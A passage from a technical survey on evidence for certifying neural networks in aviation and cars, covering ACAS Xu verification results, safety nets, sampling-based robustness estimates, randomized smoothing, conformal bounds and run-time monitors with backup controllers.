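- the intruder's heading relative to one's own
- one's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The other two, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network is used. The previous advice has five possible values, and the designers used nine values for the time, so there are 45 networks, one for each combination. Each network scores the five possible pieces of advice, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

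### The ten properties and what Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks together with Reluplex in 2017. Property 3 covers an intruder that is directly ahead and moving towards one's own aircraft. "Directly ahead" means between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. "Moving towards" means that the intruder's heading is within about 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite. One's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. For every combination of values in these ranges, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so the network must advise a turn.

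Reluplex proved property 3 on all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested it. It also proved property 4, which covers a slower intruder ahead flying in the same direction, on 42 networks. It proved property 1 on 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Property 2 was false on 35 of 36 networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* therefore overstates the results when it says that Reluplex proved a set of ten properties.

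The counterexamples to property 2 may matter little for safety. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not get the worst of the five scores when the intruder is far away and much slower. A network that violates it advises a turn that is probably unnecessary, which is a nuisance for the operator but doesn't by itself bring the two aircraft closer together.

### Collisions in the closed loop

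None of the ten properties requires that the aircraft avoid each other. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whether they do in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find the states that could lead to them. Where they could not rule out a collision, they made the cells smaller until they could, or until they found an encounter in which the original networks also let the aircraft collide.

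The analysis assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each piece of advice immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. It still found collisions under these assumptions, which favour the system. Adding sensor noise or a manoeuvring intruder to the model could not rule out these collisions, because the system must also work in good conditions.

The proofs from 2017 are still correct. Property 3 applies when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will pass each other in less than a second. If they are already at the same height, no turn can make much difference by then. A network can therefore satisfy the property even if it gave bad advice throughout the approach.

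An intruder can also cross the region that the property covers between one piece of advice and the next. If the network gives advice once a second, the distance shrinks by at least 1,940 feet in that time, and the region is only 300 feet deep. Assuming that the timing is random, the network gives advice while the intruder is inside the region in at most about 15 per cent of such head-on encounters.

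Requiring a turn at every distance would not help much either. Suppose a network outputs a weak left turn one second and a weak right turn the next. It satisfies the stronger property too, because it never outputs "clear of conflict", but the aircraft flies almost straight ahead. Avoiding a collision requires a coherent sequence of advisories.

Bak and Tran's result concerns prototype networks that researchers have used for years as a test problem, so it doesn't show that the ACAS Xu standard is unsafe. Researchers have also proved closed-loop safety properties for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source networks for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. Bak and Tran's result matters for premise 3 because someone has to choose the properties. Engineers who knew the system well wrote the ten properties, and verifiers determined whether the networks satisfied them, but the properties still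 didn't rule out collisions.

A single-decision property can still help find faults. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Engineers can act on such a finding, for example by retraining the network, before starting a closed-loop analysis.

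### Safety nets

A safety net avoids the problem of choosing properties by using the original table as the specification. Its designers proceed as follows:

1. They train a network to reproduce the table's advice.
2. They compare the network with the table over the whole input space that the table covers.
3. Wherever the two differ, or might differ, they store the table's advice in a much smaller table.
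4. In flight, the system first looks in the small table. If the current state is there, it gives the stored advice, and otherwise it runs the network.

A network that makes more mistakes therefore needs a larger table beside it, which uses more memory, but safety is unaffected because the combined system still gives the advice in the original table.

Researchers first built a safety net for part of ACAS Xu, using verifiers for the comparison. The 2026 study, by Johann Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, instead runs the network at every point of the table for HCAS and VCAS:

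| | First safety net | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers compared | 304,000 boxes with three varying inputs | Every point in the HCAS and VCAS tables |
| How they compared it | DeepPoly, then Reluplex and Planet for undecided boxes | One run of the network per point |
| Where agreement is guaranteed | Throughout each box | At the points of the grid |
| Agreement before correction | 95.4 and 95.8 per cent for two designs | At least 97 per cent in the best designs |

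The first version resembles a conventional proof of local robustness, with a table entry in place of the label. DeepPoly handled the easy boxes quickly, and the designers ran the two exact solvers on those where it returned "unknown". If no solver could prove agreement for a box, the designers stored it. An incomplete verifier is enough because each "unknown" only makes the small table a little larger. In the two designs listed in the table, the stored entries took up 162 and 39 kilobytes, compared with 122 and 218 megabytes for the networks.

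To find the design with the smallest total size, Christensen and colleagues varied the number and width of the layers, the activation function and the way the network represents its output. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons did best. The complete safety net was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS, where the small table takes up more space than the network. Both safety nets would fit into the memory of current avionics computers.

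### What the comparison with the table proves

The 2026 version needs no verifier because a table has a finite number of entries, and checking all of them is a proof. Doing so also makes premise 2 easier to meet. If engineers run the comparison with the program and processor that the aircraft will use, the results already include every rounding error, whereas a proof in exact arithmetic needs a separate analysis of those errors.

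However, the guarantee covers only the grid points. If the table has entries for distances of 1,000 and 1,200 feet, the comparison does not show what the network would advise at 1,100. The system could round each measurement to the nearest grid point before using it. Its advice would then always match an entry in the table, but the designers would have to show that an entry for a slightly different state is still good advice. The box method covers every point inside the boxes it proves.

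Both versions also cover only part of the real problem. The first fixes the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second and sets the time variable to zero. HCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than those in the 2026 study, so a memory saving measured on the small tables may not apply to the full ones.

Within these limits, a safety net fits the certification rules unusually well. The table completely specifies what the software must do. DO-333 requires such a specification when proofs replace structural coverage, and nobody can write one for a pedestrian detector. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, other researchers have already set out an argument for certifying the first version under the forthcoming joint standard. They treat full agreement with the table as an exhaustive check of the requirements.

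The study goes further and claims that EASA's guidelines require outputs that are 100 per cent correct, but the concept paper lets applicants state a limit on the network's error. "Correct" also means only that the system agrees with the table. If the collisions that Bak and Tran found occur where the networks depart from the table, a safety net would remove them. Any collisions that the table itself allows would remain, and engineers have to look for those by simulation or closed-loop analysis of the table.

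Networks that imitate a continuous calculation can't match it exactly, but a verifier may be able to bound the difference. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a method from Collins Aerospace that gives a mathematical guarantee on the error for new data, where engineers normally rely on statistics. If there is a reference to compare the network with, and the network's error is at most t for every permitted input, then its average error in operation is also at most t, whatever mixture of those inputs it receives.

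Such a proof would also be relevant to EASA's generalisation objectives, for which proofs are otherwise of little use. If a limit holds for every input, the finished network does not need the probability that EASA asks for, although EASA would have to accept the limit in its place.

### From demonstrations to approvals

ForMuLA was a research contract, and HCAS and VCAS are proof-of-concept systems. No authority had to approve or reject a product based on a proof in either case.

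Cofer suggested in 2023 that industry start with two kinds of network. The first kind has low criticality, and at level D an applicant could treat it much like any other software and test it against its requirements, perhaps adding a description of the design domain and the data. The second kind has few inputs, each a single measurement with a known range, and could in his view be used up to level A. For these networks, the applicant would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour, using formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Cofer did not yet expect networks that process images to meet these demands.

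Authorities have so far made more progress with networks of low criticality. For example, the FAA did not ask for a proof for a network that recommends a cruising altitude. Researchers have shown that some networks, including one that classifies runway signs, can fit conventional development processes up to level C. Cofer thinks proofs have a role in simple networks up to level A, but EASA and the first edition of the joint standard still exclude levels A and B.

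## Statistical and run-time alternatives to proof

An applicant whose network is too large for a verifier can still test it, and some researchers think certification should rest on test statistics anyway. *Bounding the Black Box* sets out this view in full. The view need not depend on the paper's mistaken claim that proofs can't scale beyond a few thousand neurons. Sampling only requires running the network, so it is possible even for whole language models and for commercial networks whose weights outsiders can't see.

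### How many tests a failure rate needs

The earlier calculation for 1,000 proved images gives a general rule for tests. The largest failure rate p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of passing n independent tests is

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a network passes 3,000 tests without a failure, engineers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that rate at the same confidence would take three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 342,000 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers retrain the network to correct that failure, they have to start counting again, because the earlier tests were of a different network. Applicants don't demonstrate such a rate for conventional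 software either. Under DO-178C, they provide evidence about requirements, code and tests instead.

The calculation assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in operation. Suppose a car's network fails on every image with snow, and one test image in 10,000 shows snow. A random sample of 3,000 test images has a 74 per cent chance of including none. The resulting limit of one in 1,000 on the failure rate is still correct, since the true rate is one in 10,000. But if the manufacturer sells the car in a place where a fifth of all images show snow, the network fails on a fifth of them.

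An attacker breaks the assumption more thoroughly. If one permitted input in a trillion fails, random tests will almost never find it, but an attacker who searches for failures may find it quickly and can then use it every time.

### A certificate based on sampled perturbations

The framework in *Bounding the Black Box* has two stages. First, an authority publicly sets an acceptable failure rate and the input changes that the network must tolerate. The developer then has to show, with a stated confidence, that the network's failure rate under those changes does not exceed the acceptable rate. The first stage fills a gap in the EU's AI Act, which sets no acceptable failure rate and so leaves that judgement to developers.

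The second stage uses two tools that Natan Levy, one of the framework's two authors, developed with other researchers. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, estimate the chance that a random change to one input causes a misclassification:

1. They draw random changes within the permitted region around the input.
2. They run the network on each changed input and record the highest score of any wrong class.
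3. They test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If not, they rescale the scores with a standard transformation and test again.
4. They use the fitted normal distribution to calculate how often a wrong class's score would exceed a threshold.

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA to a whole class, such as "pedestrian". It samples images of the class, applies RoMA to each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of the average.

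Fitting a normal distribution to test scores can give a very low failure rate that the data don't support. If the wrong-class scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 is six standard deviations above the average, and a normally distributed score would exceed it about once in a billion times. But the highest of 1,000 sampled scores would typically be about 0.36. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore depends on the curve still fitting far beyond the data, which 1,000 samples can't establish.

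Hoeffding's inequality needs no normal distribution, but it needs a great many images. To limit the error to t with confidence 1 − α, it requires

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}.$$

The framework's example is a rate of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, but the paper gives no sample size for it. The formula gives 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to process at a million images per second. The units also don't match, since aviation's limit is per hour and RoMA's result is per changed image.

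The score also leaves out ordinary mistakes, because gRoMA starts from images that the network classifies correctly. A detector that misses one pedestrian in twenty on unaltered images could still get an excellent score.

RoMA estimates common failures well. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, compared it with Exact Count, which calculates the true share of failing inputs. Wherever Exact Count finished within 24 hours, RoMA came within 1 per cent of its result. In a separate test on text with typing errors, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44 and 93.94 per cent, against true values of 94.61 and 93.84. Scores of this kind often fail the normality test that RoMA's formal guarantee depends on, so the estimates were good even where the guarantee did not apply. However, an error of 0.1 percentage points is a million times larger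 than a failure rate of one in a billion.

In its main example, an automatic braking system, the paper describes how a regulator could divide the permitted failure rate between sun glare, a damaged lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. This is a sensible way to plan tests, but the example contains no measured failure rate and doesn't show that a braking network could pass them. The paper also acknowledges that its framework excludes attackers and inputs outside the tested conditions.

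### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also relies on samples, but its guarantee holds against an attacker. Like the method in *TSS*, it certifies a smoothed classifier. In randomized smoothing, this classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the original classifier's most frequent answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an input can move without changing the smoothed classifier's answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of the top class, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other class. The answer stays the same within the radius

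$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The radius is an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The other classes together have a probability of at most 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

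Moving the input moves all its noisy copies by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues show that, with two classes, the worst possible original classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Even for that classifier, moving the input by 0.5 lowers the top class's probability from 99 to about 91 per cent. The probability falls to 50 per cent at a distance of 1.16, where the answer could change.

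The meaning of this radius depends on the size of the image. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, a radius of 1.16 covers every change of up to 5/255 in each number. On a photograph with 150,528 numbers, it doesn't cover every change of up to 1/255 in each number, although it allows much larger changes to a few pixels.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it from noisy copies of the input. If 300 copies all get the same class, the 3/n rule gives p_A ≥ 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence. The engineers generate the noise themselves, so the samples are certain to come from the right distribution. The guarantee therefore requires no assumption about which inputs occur in operation, and it covers any change an attacker makes within the radius. The radius grows slowly with the number of samples, and three million copies with the same class would raise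 it only to about 2.4.

The method works with a classifier of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. With 100 noisy copies per image and 30 images per second, a car would have to run the network 3,000 times a second, and the most frequent class among the 100 copies could still occasionally differ from the smoothed classifier's true output. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also points out that the usual noise gives guarantees only for round regions, although researchers have extended the method to other shapes.

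### Conformal methods in NNV and n2v

Conformal methods use samples to bound a network's outputs. An engineer chooses a probability distribution over the input region, draws calibration inputs from it, and gives each a score, such as the distance between the network's output and a predicted value. If there are 999 scores, the score of a new input from the same distribution is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th when added to them. It therefore has at least a 99 per cent chance of being no larger than the 990th smallest of the 999. This reasoning doesn't assume a normal distribution or depend on the number of unstable neurons.

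An unlucky calibration set can give a limit that is too low. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) therefore report two probabilities in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*. Coverage is the probability that a new input's output stays within the limit, and confidence is the probability that the calibration set gives a limit with at least that coverage. In the verifier NNV, Tumlin and colleagues set both to 99.9 per cent, which requires 9,230 calibration inputs per property.

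Separate bounds on each output would be very loose for a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image. Hashemi and colleagues instead collect sample outputs and enclose them in a convex shape. They add a final step to the network that clips its outputs to this shape, then use calibration inputs to bound the difference between clipped and unclipped outputs. Enlarging the shape by this bound gives a set that contains the real network's output with the stated coverage and confidence. An earlier version trained a small ReLU network as a stand-in, but NNV ran out of time or memory when many pixels could change.

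Tumlin and colleagues tried NNV's conformal mode on three randomly selected properties of TinyYOLO, a small object detector. NNV reported that all three held, taking 111 to 132 seconds for each. These results are not proofs, because the set of outputs NNV computes may omit some that the network can produce. If the property fails on a ten-thousandth of the input region, as measured by the chosen distribution, the result can still be correct as stated, but an attacker can find a counterexample.

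n2v, NNV's successor in Python, came eighth in the 2026 competition and also has a conformal mode. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for either tool. The published totals don't separate conformal answers from proofs, however, so NNV's 1,028 "proved" properties may include some that it only sampled. An applicant using either tool would have to record which mode produced each answer.

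### Run-time monitors and backup controllers

A run-time monitor checks the system while it operates. If the monitor detects a problem, a switch transfers control to a simpler component that engineers have verified by conventional means. In a related design, called a safety net, the designers know in advance where the network needs replacing.

Monitors also protect statistical evidence against changes in the environment by checking that inputs fit the distribution identified during development. Without this check, the measured performance may not carry over to new data. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a research report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, calls the check an essential prerequisite.

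In simple cases, a monitor makes evidence about the network unnecessary. Suppose a network controls a car's speed and the backup applies the brakes. Let v be the speed, a the deceleration and τ the delay before the brakes act. The monitor has to switch while the distance to a stationary obstacle is still at least

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}+v\tau .$$

At 30 metres per second, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, d is about 71 metres. The car then stops in time whatever the network commands, provided it can't speed up during the delay. But the proof now depends on the distance sensor, the switch and the brakes. On ice, with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 240 metres, so a monitor designed for a dry road would switch far too late.

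The monitor also needs a distance measurement that doesn't come from the network. If a camera network measures the distance and misses a pedestrian, the monitor will treat the road as empty. A monitor can instead check whether an image resembles the training data, but this check can flag unusual images that the network handles correctly and miss its errors on ordinary ones.

If the network fails once in 10,000 hours and the target is one failure in a billion hours, such a monitor may miss only one network failure in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, to demonstrate this, the monitor must detect 300,000 independent network failures without missing one. Waiting for that many failures in operation would take three billion hours, as long as testing the network directly. The monitor reduces the work only if engineers can produce representative failures artificially or prove something about the monitor.

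False alarms also matter, because the backup may carry its own risk. An unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway can cause a collision, and an aircraft in flight can't stop.

### Comparing the kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Main assumptions | Size reached | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof by a verifier | The property holds for every input in the region | Sound method, correct tool, matching arithmetic on the device | Image classifiers with a few million parameters, more with few inputs | A property that misses the hazard, inputs outside the region |
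| Tests without a failure | The failure rate is below about 3/n | Independent inputs, drawn as in operation | Any network that can run | A changed environment, an attacker, very low target rates |
| RoMA and gRoMA | Random changes rarely cause an error | Normal scores, representative images | Language models | Rare failures that the fitted curve misses, an attacker |
| Randomized smoothing | The smoothed classifier's answer is constant within an L2 radius | Enough noisy copies, the smoothed classifier is the one in use | ImageNet classifiers | Larger or differently shaped changes, a wrong original answer |
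| Conformal methods | Nearly all outputs lie in a computed set | New inputs follow the calibration distribution | Object detectors and segmentation networks | An attacker, a different distribution |
| Monitor and backup | The system stays safe when the network fails | Timely detection, a working switch, a safe backup | Any network | Missed failures, faults shared with the network |

### Combining them in one safety case

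The crosswind controller shows how these methods could work together. A verifier proved that its network keeps the car on the road if each position reading is within 0.25 metres of the truth. Suppose a camera network supplies the position. No one can prove that its error stays within 0.25 metres in all weather, so the manufacturer adds a second, independent position sensor that is accurate to 0.1 metres.

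A monitor compares the two and hands over to a backup if they differ by more than 0.15 metres. As long as the second sensor meets its limit, a camera error that goes unnoticed can't exceed 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25 metres, which is what the proof about the steering network requires. The safety case then needs several kinds of evidence:

- a proof of the steering network's property, with an analysis of rounding on the car's computer
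- conventional verification of the monitor, the switch and the backup
- test statistics on how often each position source exceeds its limit
- robustness or conformal results for the camera network, which mainly help to show that noise won't cause constant handovers

An error goes undetected only if both position sources are wrong at once. If the camera network exceeds its limit in at most one hour in 10,000 and the second sensor in at most one in 100,000, independent failures would coincide about once in a billion hours. Supporting those two rates takes 30,000 and 300,000 failure-free hours, instead of the three billion needed to test the combined rate directly, but this guarantees only 90 per cent confidence that both limits hold.

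The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the two sensors fail independently. Heavy snow could hide the road markings from the camera and disturb the second sensor at the same time, so the manufacturer would have to test for such shared causes. The backup also has to stop the car on the road without knowing which of the two readings is wrong, and that requires a separate proof.
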